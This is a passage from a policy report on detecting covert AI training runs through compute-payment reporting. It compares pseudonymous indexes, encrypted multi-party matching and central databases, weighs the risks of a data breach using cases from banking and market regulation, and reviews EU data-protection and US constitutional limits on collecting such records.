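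As with Seferis and Fist's customer identifiers, all three providers must use the same pseudonym for the investor, and the obvious way to do that gives the investor little protection.

Each provider could put the owner's company registration number through a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of characters. The same number always produces the same string, and nobody can run the calculation backwards. But an attacker can still find the number behind a string by hashing every possible number. If registration numbers have eight digits, there are only 100 million of them, so a computer that hashes a million a second can try them all in under two minutes and record which string belongs to which company. The attacker can do it even faster with a public company register, which lists the numbers actually in use.

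Adding random text to each number before hashing it would make the table useless, but if each provider chose its own text, the investor would have three different pseudonyms. If the providers instead shared one secret key, any of them could build the table, as could anyone who stole the key.

A better arrangement would give the key to a separate organisation that turns registration numbers into pseudonyms and never sees the amounts of compute. The index would contain the amounts but not the registration numbers. Matching the two would require both the key and the index, so the protection depends on keeping the two organisations independent. A government that controls both could order them to cooperate.

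Hashing also requires the original information to match exactly. The same company name written with "Ltd" and with "Limited" would produce completely different strings. Registration numbers would avoid this problem, but many beneficial owners are people who don't have one. Providers would have to agree on a standard identifier for them, or use methods that can match similar names.

Pseudonyms can't hide the largest customers. An entry equivalent to more than a million rented H100s would almost certainly belong to OpenAI or Anthropic. An official with access to the index could therefore follow these companies' computing from month to month, even though the index doesn't name them.

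As with a central database, providers could lie about the totals, and the authority could check those totals against each provider's stock of chips. It would notice a missing report just as easily. After finding a match, it would also depend on the providers for details, which may not help much. For example, it might look for regular exchanges of data between the three rentals to tell whether they belonged to one training run. But Kryś and colleagues note that the sites used to train INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A developer could lengthen the interval further to make the pattern harder to recognise.

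### Adding up totals that nobody can see

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to one another. In the example, the three providers can learn that the investor's total exceeds 100 without revealing their individual amounts of 40, 35 and 30, or the total of 105.

Each provider splits its number into three random-looking shares. The shares add up to the number if everyone ignores the thousands, so that 1,035 counts as 35. Each provider keeps one share, sends one to each of the other two providers, and then adds up the shares it holds.

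| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Sum without the thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A's 40 units | 312 | 905 | 823 | 2,040 → 40 |
| Provider B's 35 units | 671 | 118 | 246 | 1,035 → 35 |
| Provider C's 30 units | 58 | 487 | 485 | 1,030 → 30 |
| Sum of the shares held | 1,041 → 41 | 1,510 → 510 | 1,554 → 554 | 1,105 → 105 |

Provider B receives 312's counterpart, 905, from Provider A, but any total from 0 to 999 is still possible for Provider A because B doesn't know the other two shares. If the providers published 41, 510 and 554, everyone could work out that the total is 105. To reveal only whether it exceeds 100, they keep those sums secret and continue:

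1. Provider A subtracts 101 from its 41 and, again ignoring the thousands, gets 940. The three sums now represent 4. If the total had been 100 or less, they would have wrapped round to a number between 899 and 999.
2. The providers jointly create a random number that none of them knows, and hold each of its digits in shares. Suppose it is 640. They add it to the 4 and publish the result, 644, which reveals nothing because the random number could have been anything.
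3. The total exceeds 100 only if the secret random number is between 145 and 644. The providers check this using the shares of its digits and publish only the answer, which is yes.

These small numbers work for totals up to 600 units, and real systems use much larger ones. The addition needs very few messages between the providers, but the comparison needs many more.

The answer itself reveals a little. Provider A knows that it sold 40 units, so it learns that the other two together sold more than 60. If B and C pool their figures, they can work out that A sold more than 35. Repeated queries reveal more. An authority that could ask about any threshold could find the exact total between 0 and 600 in at most ten questions, by halving the range each time.

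Differential privacy adds a small random error to results, which can limit what repeated queries reveal. Li and colleagues caution that it also makes the results less accurate. For compute, this loss of accuracy would probably be acceptable, because the totals already depend on an assumed utilisation. An error of one or two units would matter only for owners very close to the threshold.

The example so far involves one investor whom all three providers have identified. Finding an unknown owner requires a calculation that takes in every provider's customer list, matches the owners, adds up their compute and releases only the names of those whose total is above 100 units. Li and colleagues outline a similar process for banks. Their process would first match customers' records without revealing names, then run the analysis on encrypted data and decrypt only the few suspicious cases.

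Suitable software is becoming available. *CryptDough* (2026) presents a system for secure multi-party computation that can run database-style queries, analyse data over time, and combine the two. Adding up each owner's purchases over 18 months is a query of this kind. However, the paper describes current uses of the technology as "niche".

### When a provider cheats or drops out

Encrypted matching hides false reports along with true ones. If Provider C enters 20 units instead of 30, the total is 95 and the answer is no, even though the cryptography worked correctly. To catch this, the authority would need to inspect C's billing records separately, preferably after requiring every provider to file a sealed copy of its inputs that the provider could not change later.

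Measurements from the chips would be harder to falsify than a provider's accounts. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that ordinary accounting might not detect deliberately false FLOP figures, such as those from a developer that claims to use 80 per cent of its own data centre for inference while using all of it to train one model. The proposed hardware would count operations on the chips and record data entering from outside, so that a developer could not leave out work done earlier or elsewhere. A log of a million sources would take only about 30 megabytes. Chips with such counters are not yet in use, so for now the calculation would have to rely on what providers enter.

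A provider can also stop the calculation. In the example, if B withholds its 510, the remaining 41 and 554 are useless. *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (2025) explains that protocols designed to stay secure even if most participants are dishonest commonly stop as soon as they detect misbehaviour, and may never produce a result. This protects everyone's data, but a provider that wanted to shield a customer could make the search fail every time. The law would have to penalise failed searches as it penalises missing reports, and the system would have to identify who caused the failure.

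The providers could instead split each number so that any two of the three shares are enough to recover it. The search would then still work if one provider dropped out, but any two providers could also work together to read the third's data.

| | Questions to providers | Central database | Pseudonymous index | Encrypted matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority sees | Answers about named owners, or a list of owners above a set level | Every reported customer's name and purchases | Everyone's totals, but names only after a match | Only the owners above the threshold |
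| Can it find an unknown owner? | Yes, with a two-stage search | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the calculation covers all customers |
| Time to answer | Weeks | Seconds, using data up to six months old if reports are half-yearly | Seconds for the total, days for the name | Unknown for compute |
| If a provider lies | Hard to notice without an inspection | The authority can compare reports with the provider's chips | The same comparison works | The false number stays hidden without an audit |
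| If a provider does not respond | Other answers remain usable | The missing report is obvious | The missing report is obvious | The whole search may fail |
| Who can misuse access | Providers can warn suspects; officials can ask for too many names | Officials can browse every customer | Anyone with both the key and the index can identify everyone | Officials can learn more through repeated queries |

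*The speed of the first and third methods assumes that providers answer promptly.*

Encrypted matching therefore gives the authority the least unnecessary information, while a central database makes providers easiest to check. An authority could combine some of these strengths by using encrypted matching to find owners above the threshold, then demanding full records for only those owners. It would still need to routinely inspect providers whose customers never appeared in the results.

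### Trials in banking

No published proposal for cloud providers appears to specify a system of encrypted matching. In 2024, Heim and colleagues suggested "privacy-preserving information sharing" between providers as a way to find divided training runs, but they didn't explain how it would work. Avellar and Grunewald's platform and Seferis and Fist's customer identifiers are more recent, but neither involves calculating on encrypted data. The evidence that encrypted matching works comes from finance.

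FIU.net, a network of financial-intelligence units in the EU, probably has the longest experience with this technology. According to Li and colleagues, its members have used a matching method called Ma3tch for more than a decade to find suspects they have in common without exchanging full lists. That is good evidence that authorities will use the technology routinely. But the network compares lists of suspects, so its experience is relevant to searching for names, not to adding up purchases by unknown owners.

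A system in Estonia is closer to what compute providers would need. AML Bridge, from the company Salv, began as a trial at Estonia's four largest banks and later expanded to every bank in the country. Each bank encrypts its data before sending it, and three trusted hosts combine the data using secure multi-party computation. A bank can limit which questions others may ask about its data, and does not learn who is asking. Compute providers might prefer an arrangement like this over exchanging shares directly with their competitors.

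In the largest test that Li and colleagues describe, Australia's Fintel Alliance, a partnership between the financial-intelligence agency AUSTRAC and private companies, tried homomorphic encryption on a sample of real data covering more than 100 million accounts. The network connecting the institutions was simulated, so the test is better evidence about handling large volumes of data than about getting real companies to cooperate. In a smaller British trial, three banks analysed encrypted transactions from about 200,000 accounts of small and medium-sized businesses and identified possible money-laundering networks.

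Only one of these projects has a measured improvement in detection. Bank of New York Mellon used secure multi-party computation to train fraud-detection software on data from different jurisdictions. The software then produced 20 per cent fewer false alarms and detected 20 per cent more real cases. The figures are encouraging, but the benefit came from training on more data, and the bank combined its own records rather than those of competitors.

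Li and colleagues give no running times for these trials, so it is hard to predict how long a search of compute records would take. The amount of data should not be the main obstacle, because searching the records of fewer than ten large providers and the 50,000 customers in the earlier invented example is a far smaller problem than searching 100 million bank accounts. Getting every provider to use the same identifiers and take part on the same day could easily take more work than the calculation.

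The Australian work might also help when a developer hides behind several companies. AUSTRAC's FinTracer method follows money through several banks without telling them whom the authority suspects. Each account has an encrypted tag, which starts at one if the account received suspicious money directly and at zero otherwise. When one account has paid another, the payer's bank sends the payer's tag to the recipient's bank, which adds it to the recipient's tag. Neither bank can read the tags. After several rounds, the authority decrypts them, and any account whose tag is above zero has received money that came from the suspicious source.

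If the three companies in the example had named three different owners, none of the four storage methods would have connected their rentals. FinTracer could connect the rentals even if the money had passed through two or three other banks, but only if the authority already suspected the account that funded them. Shared funding would not prove that the companies were working together.

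## What could a data breach expose, and when is central storage worth that risk?

A thief who broke into a central database of compute payments could see how much computing every large customer rents. A young company's file, for example, might show 5,000 H100s reserved for ninety days. From that, a rival could estimate that the company was preparing a training run of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and guess when the model would be ready.

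| Information | What it could reveal | Who might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and hours | The largest training run the customer could carry out | Rival developers, foreign intelligence services |
| Start and end dates | When a run might finish and a new model might follow | Rivals planning a release, stock traders |
| Provider's name | Which suppliers the developer depends on | Competing providers, hackers looking for a way in |
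| Amount paid | Discounts, and how fast a start-up is spending its money | Competing providers, other customers, investors |
| Location of the chips | Where to spy, steal or sabotage | Foreign states, criminals |
| Owners' personal details | Home addresses and identity numbers | Identity thieves, extortionists |
| The authority's own searches | Who is under suspicion | Developers with something to hide |

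Records of advance payments would be especially sensitive because they show what a developer plans to do. Leaked payment totals would do less harm to the largest developers, since Epoch AI already publishes estimates of theirs, than to a start-up that outsiders don't track.

A leak of OpenAI's bills illustrates what outsiders can infer from compute payments. In *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, Zitron used unnamed documents to report that OpenAI spent $3.77 billion on inference in Microsoft's cloud in 2024 and $8.67 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The $3.65 billion spent in the last of those quarters would pay for about 826,000 H100s running continuously for the whole quarter at $2 per chip-hour. The documents also listed OpenAI's payments to Microsoft under an agreement to share 20 per cent of its revenue. Zitron used these to calculate that OpenAI's 2024 revenue was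 at least $2.47 billion, although press reports had projected $3.7 billion.

Zitron could not explain the gap, and both companies declined to comment to the Financial Times, so the figures may be incomplete. An incomplete leak can still hurt a company if investors believe it. The documents also listed inference separately, which a compute-payment report would not do, so a thief might learn more from a provider's own accounts than from the authority's database.

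### Thieves, insiders and officials

Outsiders steal records by breaking in or by using someone else's login. Insiders leak records they have permission to read. The officials in charge can misuse records without a break-in or a leak, by illegally using them to help a favoured company or pressure a critic, for example.

The best-known insider leak of financial reports led to the FinCEN Files, a 2020 investigation by BuzzFeed News. Natalie Mayflower Sours Edwards, a senior adviser at FinCEN, passed suspicious-activity reports to a reporter from October 2017 until her arrest a year later. She had access to the reports and saved them, with thousands of other sensitive files, to a flash drive FinCEN had given her (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Former Senior FinCEN Employee Sentenced To Six Months In Prison*). She then photographed reports and sent the pictures through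 an encrypted app.

Nicodemus, of the trade publication Compliance Week, puts the leak at 2,100 reports. That is about 0.04 per cent of those FinCEN received in fiscal 2025, but OCCRP's *FinCEN Files Whistleblower Handed 6 Month Sentence* (2021) values the transfers in them at more than $2 trillion. A leak can therefore be serious even if it involves a tiny part of a database. Edwards said she was a whistleblower who had tried official channels first. An employee of a compute authority who thought a developer was endangering the public might also leak reports.

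In January 2026, an outsider broke into FICOBA, the central list of French bank accounts. The Record's *Attackers breach France's national bank account database* reports that the hacker posed as a civil servant whose login gave access to the list. The hacker may have reached 1.2 million of its more than 300 million accounts before officials noticed. American Banker's *1.2 million French bank accounts exposed in breach* reports that officials had contained the intrusion by mid-February. The stolen data included names, addresses and account numbers, but FICOBA holds no balances or transactions. The login existed so that ministries could exchange information, and each agency given access to a compute database would add more logins that hackers could steal.

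Sensitive records also end up outside the database meant to protect them. The OCC (2025), which supervises US national banks, told bank chief executives in a letter that an intruder had read its staff's emails through a service account with administrator privileges. Information Security Buzz, citing Bloomberg, reports that the intruder reached about 150,000 emails in 103 accounts from May or June 2024 until February 2025. Some contained financial data that examiners used to supervise banks. A compute authority would face the same risk, since its analysts would surely email one another about suspicious customers.

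A breach can also make later reporting worse. The Paypers' *Banks restrict data transfers to OCC amid cybersecurity concerns* reports that Bank of America began sending information through channels it considered safer, while Citigroup made no change, reportedly because of existing oversight conditions. A law could stop compute providers from withholding reports after a breach, but they could still report more slowly and be less willing to volunteer information.

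Misuse by officials is harder to spot from outside because their searches can look like ordinary work. A case at the American bank Wells Fargo illustrates the problem, although it involved private employees rather than officials. Staff used their access to customers' personal information, and sometimes forged data, to sign customers up for products. Lawyers for the customers estimated that staff might have opened 3.5 million unauthorised accounts. The consultancy Charles River Associates cites the case in a report that the US stock-market regulator published with a proposed rule change (SEC, 2021).

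### Eight ways to misuse a market database

That report assesses the risk of a breach at the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a central record of orders and trades on all US stock and options exchanges. CAT's customer database covers more than 100 million people, companies and trusts. The exchanges and the industry body that ran CAT commissioned the report to support capping their liability to each firm that submits data at no more than $500 a year. They therefore stood to benefit from a finding that serious breaches were unlikely and that lawsuits would not improve security.

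Charles River Associates considered eight kinds of misuse. Five have close equivalents in a compute database.

| Misuse of CAT | Difficulty | Severity | Equivalent for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading on secret information | Relatively low | Medium to high | Buying a provider's shares after seeing a huge order |
| Finding out whom regulators are investigating | Average | Medium to high | Learning that the authority has searched for your company |
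| Stealing customer lists | Very high | Medium to high | Courting a competitor's largest customers |
| Deleting or adding records to hide fraud | Very high | High to extreme | Removing your own rentals before anyone adds them up |
| Adding records to incriminate someone | Very high | High to extreme | Making a rival appear to have a covert training run |

*Charles River Associates made the ratings for CAT. The compute equivalents are illustrations.*

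Medium severity means a loss of about $500,000, high means $5 million to $50 million, and extreme means more than $100 million. The ratings are judgements, but some evidence supports the one for trading. In 2016, hackers broke into EDGAR, the SEC's filing system, to read company filings before publication. Another group stole corporate announcements from newswires, and traders working with it allegedly made more than $100 million. Those hackers did not know how to trade on the information, so they sold it or took a share of the profits. Someone who stole compute records could likewise sell them without understanding AI.

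A covert developer would gain most from deleting records. To hide a trade in CAT, a hacker would have to alter the final corrected data or delete both the exchange's and the broker's reports of the trade. A compute authority could get similar protection by comparing providers' reports with banks' reports, or by requiring providers to keep the originals. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that the SEC proposed a similar rule for CAT in November 2026, which would require firms to keep what they report for at least three years.

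The report is less helpful on how often breaches happen. Among finance and insurance companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, those that had suffered a malicious breach had an average of 8.8 and a median of two in ten years. These counts leave out companies that had no breach, so an authority cannot use them to calculate the yearly chance of one. The average breach cost $23.0 million and the median $3.2 million, but these are mainly costs to the organisation that lost the data, such as investigations, fines and lost business. With compute records, much of the harm would fall on the developers whose plans became known.

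### One store or ten

A simple model can still show how the two arrangements compare:

Expected yearly loss = the sum, over all stores, of (chance of a breach in a year × loss if it happens)

As an invented example, suppose a breach of one central database would cause $100 million of harm and has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. The alternative is ten smaller stores, each with a tenth of the records. They have less money for security, so each has a 3 per cent chance of a breach each year, which would cause $10 million of harm.

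| | One central store | Ten separate stores |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | 1% × $100 million = $1 million | 10 × 3% × $10 million = $3 million |
| Chance of at least one breach in a year | 1% | 26% |
| Chance of losing all the records in a year | 1% | About 6 in 10^16 |

*The last two figures for ten stores assume that breaches are independent.*

The central store has a lower expected loss than separate stores, but it is far more likely to lose everything at once. Losing all the records together would often be worse than losing them a tenth at a time, because a thief with the whole database could add up a developer's rentals across providers, just as the authority can. But a developer that rents everything from one provider gains little from separate storage. Separate stores would also differ in size, so a breach at the largest cloud company could expose a large share of the market's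 records.

Shared software can remove most of the advantage of separate stores. Suppose all ten stores use the same program, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a flaw in it exposes them all. If each store's total chance of a breach remains 3 per cent, the expected loss is still $3 million, but the chance of losing everything rises from almost zero to about 1 per cent, the same as for the central store. If the flaw adds to each store's existing risk, the expected loss also rises, to almost $4 million. Encrypted matching could create this problem, because providers have to run compatible software. Good shared software might still be safer than ten programs written by small security teams.

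The comparison so far makes central storage look safer than it is, because it treats the database as a replacement for the ten stores. Like CESOP, the database would add a target without removing any, because cloud providers would keep their billing records anyway. It would therefore raise the expected loss by $1 million a year, from $3 million to $4 million, or by $2 million if the ability to combine the records makes a breach of the database twice as harmful.

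### What the database has to find

Central storage is worth this extra risk only if

additional covert runs found per year × harm avoided per run > additional expected loss per year

If central storage adds $1 million a year to expected losses and helps find one extra covert run every ten years, each of those detections must prevent more than $10 million of harm for the storage to be worth the risk. If it helps find only one extra run every hundred years, that detection must prevent more than $100 million of harm.

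"Additional" means compared with the best alternative. A two-stage search of the providers' records, a pseudonymous index or encrypted matching could also find an unknown owner whose purchases exceed the threshold. The benefit of the central database therefore includes only the runs that these methods would miss, perhaps because a provider lied or the answer came too late, and there could be almost no such runs.

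The database would also prevent less harm than a covert run could do. If the authority finds the run only after training has ended, it can at best stop the developer from releasing the model. If an employee would have reported the run a week later, the database leads to detection only a week earlier.

The calculation should also include running costs. According to Mondaq's *The CAT's Ninth Life*, the SEC estimated in 2016 that CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year to operate, but by 2025 it cost more than $248 million. CAT processes every order and trade in its markets, so a database of compute payments should be much cheaper. Even so, staffing the database could easily cost more each year than the $1 million expected loss in the example.

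No authority has operated a central compute database, so nobody has measured how many extra covert runs one would find or how often hackers would break into it. The harm avoided per run has to be forecast, since the authority is trying to prevent that harm. The loss from a breach might be the easiest to estimate, because developers could say how much they would pay to keep their rentals secret, though they would have a reason to exaggerate.

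The forecast of harm can easily decide the result. Someone who expects a covert run to cause $10 billion of avoidable harm would accept the database in the example even if it detected only one extra run every 10,000 years. Nobody could test a detection rate that low, and the same reasoning would justify almost any kind of surveillance. Supporters of a central database should therefore have to explain which runs the other methods would miss, rather than rely on how bad a covert run could be.

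### Making a breach less harmful

An authority can reduce the loss from a breach by storing less or by making the records harder to use, but most of these measures make detection harder. Suppose one measure cuts the expected loss from $1 million to $600,000 a year but causes the authority to miss one more covert run every hundred years. The measure is worth adopting if finding that run would have prevented less than $40 million of harm.

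Storing fewer fields can limit the harm from a breach. CAT's managers originally planned to store Social Security numbers and account numbers. Charles River Associates thought that a successful hack would have had extreme consequences if the database held those numbers, but rated the likely severity of identity theft as medium to high without them. In February 2025, the SEC went further and ended the reporting of most individuals' names, addresses and birth years. In its order, quoted in the Federal Register, the SEC found that the benefits of collecting them "no longer justify the associated risks". Identifiers derived from Social Security numbers stay in the database, so regulators can still follow one customer's trades.

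According to FTF News' *The SEC is exempting personal data from the CAT process*, the SEC acknowledged that regulators who need a name may have to ask the broker, which takes time and manual work. SEC (2026) describes the end of personal-data reporting as permanent, and the November proposal would keep it that way.

An authority could still add up each owner's chip-hours from a compute database that left out prices and chip locations. But without prices, it could not check the provider's report against the bank's. An inspector who needed a chip's location would have to ask the provider, which might warn the customer. Leaving out companies' addresses would be a greater loss, because a shared address is one sign that apparently unrelated companies are linked.

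**Short retention** reduces how much a breach can expose. If reports arrive at a steady rate, a database that keeps them for 18 months holds 15 per cent as many as one that keeps them for ten years. The expected loss falls by less than 85 per cent, because recent records are the most valuable to a thief. But short retention also makes slow training runs harder to find. If the investor with three companies in the earlier example spread the same 105 units of compute evenly over two years, the database would never hold records of more than about 79 units, which is below the threshold of 100.

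Delayed reports would be less useful to a rival or stock trader who obtained them in a breach, but also less useful to the authority. A six-month delay would hide a ninety-day run until after it ended, while a one-month delay would still leave time to intervene. The authority could accept longer delays for developers that have declared their runs and require prompt reports on everyone else. That would protect many of the most valuable secrets, but a developer could declare one run to delay the discovery of another, undeclared one.

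**Access logs.** Logging every search and download barely weakens detection and addresses all three threats, if someone reads the log. An alarm for unusually large downloads might have exposed Edwards when she copied thousands of files. To catch official misuse, the person reading the log should work outside the agency, since managers who order improper searches will not report themselves. CAT's customer database goes further by allowing searches but no bulk downloads. A strict limit on searches would hinder a compute authority, however, because analysts looking for an unknown owner have to examine everyone. The log itself also needs protection, because it shows whom the authority suspects.

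**Separate keys.** CAT stores trades and customers' identities in separate databases, with different encryption keys and different staff. If a thief has a 1 per cent chance a year of breaking into each database, and the break-ins are independent, the chance of getting both in one year is 0.01 per cent. The expected loss from linked records then falls from $1 million to $10,000. The separation fails if a single account can open both databases, as an administrator account like the one in the OCC breach could. It also doesn't stop an insider with permission to see both.

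Separation also hides clues from honest analysts. They could add up the compute under each pseudonym, but could not see that three pseudonyms belonged to companies with the same address. The organisation that holds the identities could look for such links and give the analysts only the result. This would preserve most of the protection, but the organisation's staff would need the skills to recognise shell companies, and every new lead would have to pass between two agencies.

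## What do data-protection and constitutional law allow?

A compute-payment report would contain companies' business plans and personal details of the people who own and run those companies. The law protects these two kinds of information differently.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, not companies, so it does not apply to the young company's chips, rental dates and payments. It does apply to the name of the director who signed the contract, and to the birth dates and home addresses that Egan and Heim would have providers collect. If a researcher rents chips as a sole trader, the whole file is personal data, because the business and the person are the same.

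An authority has to group rentals by owner to find divided training runs, and this brings more of the data under the GDPR. In the earlier example of an investor with three companies, each rental describes a company, but the total of 105 units describes what one person controls, so the GDPR very probably applies to that total. The authority therefore cannot avoid data-protection law by targeting only companies.

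Companies can protect their plans as trade secrets or through contracts, but neither prevents the law from requiring a report. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive does not override laws that require companies to disclose information to public authorities in the public interest. Contracts often have a similar exception. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a law-journal note on US constitutional limits, points out, for example, that Amazon's terms let it disclose customers' content when the law or a binding order requires it. Trade-secret law matters more once the authority has the reports. In the United States, a federal employee who discloses a company's confidential business information without legal authority commits a crime.

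### Applying the GDPR to a report

An authority would need a law that lets it collect the reports, and the law would have to satisfy several principles.

Necessity means collecting only the personal data the purpose requires, and choosing a less intrusive method if it works as well. A provider needs an owner's birth date and identity number to check who the owner is. The authority needs only an identifier that is the same at every provider, so the other details should stay with the provider. A government that wanted a central database of names would also have to explain why a two-stage search or a pseudonymous index was not good enough.

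Proportionality means weighing the intrusion against the benefit. If each of the 50,000 customers in the earlier hypothetical example has two owners, the authority collects data on 100,000 people to look for five covert runs. The higher threshold cuts the list to 2,000 customers and therefore 4,000 people. That is easier to defend in court, but it misses runs that developers split up. In the authority's favour, each report reveals little about anyone's private life, only that they own a company that rents chips.

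Purpose limitation requires the law to state what the data are for and restricts their use for anything else. If the stated purpose is finding undeclared training runs, a tax inspector could not search the reports for unpaid tax unless another law allowed it.

Storage limitation means deleting personal data once the purpose no longer requires them. Keeping payment reports for eighteen months would match Seferis and Fist's estimate of the longest time a developer would spend on a frontier model. Keeping them for ten years, the limit proposed for national copies of VAT payment data, would be much harder to justify. Deleting reports of small rentals sooner would protect more people, but it could also erase the evidence of a training run divided into small rentals.

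### What the EU's supervisor wanted changed in CESOP

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees EU institutions and advises on new laws. Its *Opinion 1/2019 on two legislative proposals relating to combating VAT fraud* (2019) accepted the need for anti-fraud measures and did not object to central storage. It recommended limiting what the database could do.

The drafts stated in their preambles that officials could use the data only against VAT fraud. The EDPS wanted this limit in the binding articles too, to prevent "function creep", in which officials gradually find new uses for data they already have. It also strongly recommended keeping consumers' identities out of the reports. It expected to review the standard reporting format before the Commission adopted it. A fixed format helps stop payment companies from sending unnecessary data.

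A compute authority would need to know who the payer is, but it could follow the spirit of the advice about consumers by leaving out of the reports the buyer's employees and anyone else who doesn't own or control the company.

The EDPS also welcomed a rule that tax officials could use CESOP information only after checking it against other VAT data. The equivalent rule for compute would require officials to check every flagged owner against the list of declared runs before acting.

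People's right to see their own data is harder to reconcile with an investigation. Under the GDPR, the investor could ask what data the authority held on them, and the answer might reveal that the authority had linked the three companies. EU law allows governments to restrict this right where strictly necessary. The existing VAT regulation said that member states "shall" restrict it. The EDPS preferred either "may", which would let each country judge whether a restriction was necessary, or precise restrictions in the EU law itself. A compute law could delay access while an inquiry was open and allow it afterwards, so that someone wrongly recorded as the owner of twenty companies could discover the mistake.

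### The EU court on bulk retention

The Court of Justice of the European Union has set stricter limits. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down an EU law that made telecoms companies keep records of almost everyone's calls, messages and locations for six months to two years. The law applied even to people with no connection to crime, and it did not properly limit officials' access.

In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the court ruled that a country may not require general and indiscriminate retention of these records to fight crime. The country may require targeted retention to fight serious crime, but a court or independent body must normally approve access beforehand. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court allowed general retention for a limited period if a country faces a genuine and serious threat to national security that is present or foreseeable.

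A compute-reporting law would be much easier to defend than these telecoms laws, because it would cover only customers above a threshold and because chip rentals reveal much less about a person than phone calls and movements. But failing to declare a training run under the AI Act leads to a fine and is not obviously a serious crime. A government would therefore have to justify the law on national-security grounds or keep the intrusion small enough for a less serious offence to justify it. A high threshold, short retention periods and independent approval before officials see names would all help.

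In *WM and Sovim* (2022), the court struck down an EU rule that gave the general public access to national registers of companies' beneficial owners. It considered this a serious interference with privacy, because anyone could look up a person's investments, keep the information and pass it on. Tax and law-enforcement authorities kept their access, so a compute authority could probably use owners' names but should not publish them.

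The ruling makes it harder for compute providers to find out who owns their customers. EU law gives banks access to the registers for checking their customers, but that access does not extend to cloud companies. A law that required cloud companies to identify beneficial owners should also give them access to the registers.

### When US officials can demand records without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Officials looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant from a judge, but they can often obtain business records without one.

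In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act, despite opponents' argument that a bank keeping records under government orders acts as a government agent and "seizes" its customers' records. The court also upheld the Act's duty to report large cash transactions with the customer's name, address, occupation and social security number. It found this information limited and sufficiently related to Congress's concern about misuse of such transactions.

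After *Shultz* addressed what banks must report, the U.S. Supreme Court considered in *United States v. Miller* (1976) whether a customer can object when officials ask for the bank's records. Prosecutors had obtained Miller's records from two banks by subpoena, a legal demand that needs no warrant. The court ruled that Miller had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the records because he had voluntarily given the information to the banks. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. The young company gave its order to a provider and its payment instructions to a bank, so under *Miller* it probably could not object if officials demanded either record.

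The Stored Communications Act adds some protection. It lets officials use a subpoena to obtain a cloud customer's name, address, type of service and means of payment, but they generally need at least a court order for other records, which probably include a detailed list of chip-hours. Congress could create an exception for compute reports, but an agency that tried to do so without Congress could face a legal challenge.

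In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to seven days of location records from a mobile-phone company. The court reasoned that the records revealed a person's movements in great detail, and that people do not really choose to share them because they need a phone to take part in modern life.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended this to two hours of location data that Google had stored for a user. Police investigating a bank robbery had asked Google which phones had been nearby, and eventually obtained three names. The Court ruled that this was a search, even though the user had turned on the location service himself. It left a lower court to decide whether the police's warrant was valid.

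The most relevant recent decision for compute reports came in December 2025, when the Eleventh Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, upheld a law requiring companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury. The court reasoned that the duty applied uniformly, left no room for arbitrary choices, and demanded no more detail than the reports in *Shultz*. It also noted that the law restricts which agencies can see the data and requires regular audits. A duty to report every rental above a fixed capacity would share most of these features.

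However, the challenge before the court sought to strike down the law for everyone, and such challenges rarely succeed. A particular company could still challenge how the law applies to it. The decision also did not restore reporting by American companies. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CTA Update*, an interim FinCEN rule still exempts domestic companies and US beneficial owners. If the young company were American, a compute authority could not rely on that database to identify its owners.

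### Lu's line between metrics and content

Lu distinguishes objective information about compute from the customer's own data. Names, payment details, the amount of compute bought and usage logs resemble dialed phone numbers, which the Supreme Court has left unprotected because phone companies record them for ordinary business purposes. Training data and models are more like the contents of a call. Lu argues that a customer who encrypts them has a reasonable expectation of privacy, like someone who locks a briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees. He compares encryption to translation into another language, which the Fourth Amendment has not historically protected.

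*Chatrie*, decided after Lu wrote, strengthens the argument about content. The majority compared location records to emails and documents, which users reasonably consider their own even when Google stores them. It also repeated *Carpenter*'s contrast between location data and bank records, which supports the other half of Lu's distinction.

A reporting law could also raise Fourth Amendment problems by making providers search on the government's behalf. The amendment does not normally apply to a company that examines its own systems for its own reasons, but it can if the company is acting as a government agent. Several appeals courts have found that internet companies do not become agents merely because they must report the child-abuse images they find, since the law does not make them look for those images. Lu concludes that the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would not have made providers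 agents either, because it applied only when a provider knew of a training run. A duty to classify every workload, which Seferis and Fist's method would need, is more likely to make providers agents.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts are fairly lenient toward mandatory commercial disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. Lu thinks that requiring a report of who used how much compute would be constitutional, but that a duty to judge whether a model could help with cyberattacks might not be, because the answer is partly an opinion.

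Lu's most contested claim is that forcing providers to write software to break their own encryption would be compelled speech. Some courts have treated encryption code as protected expression, but several commentators argue that purely functional code isn't protected. The issue arose in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to unlock an iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts could settle the question.

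| Information | Which side of Lu's line? |
|---|---|
| Customer's name, bank account and payments | Permitted |
| Chips, hours and dates | Permitted |
| FLOP estimated with a formula set by law | Probably permitted |
| Data exchanged between workloads | Uncertain, especially if it requires new monitoring |
| Provider's opinion that a customer is suspicious | Doubtful, because it is subjective |
| Customer's code, training data or model | Not without a warrant |

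*Rows three to five apply Lu's reasoning to proposals from earlier sections.*

The fifth row may be too pessimistic, since American banks have had to file suspicious-activity reports for decades. Even so, it is another reason to prefer a fixed reporting threshold to one that depends on a provider's judgement.

### Are payments really just business records?

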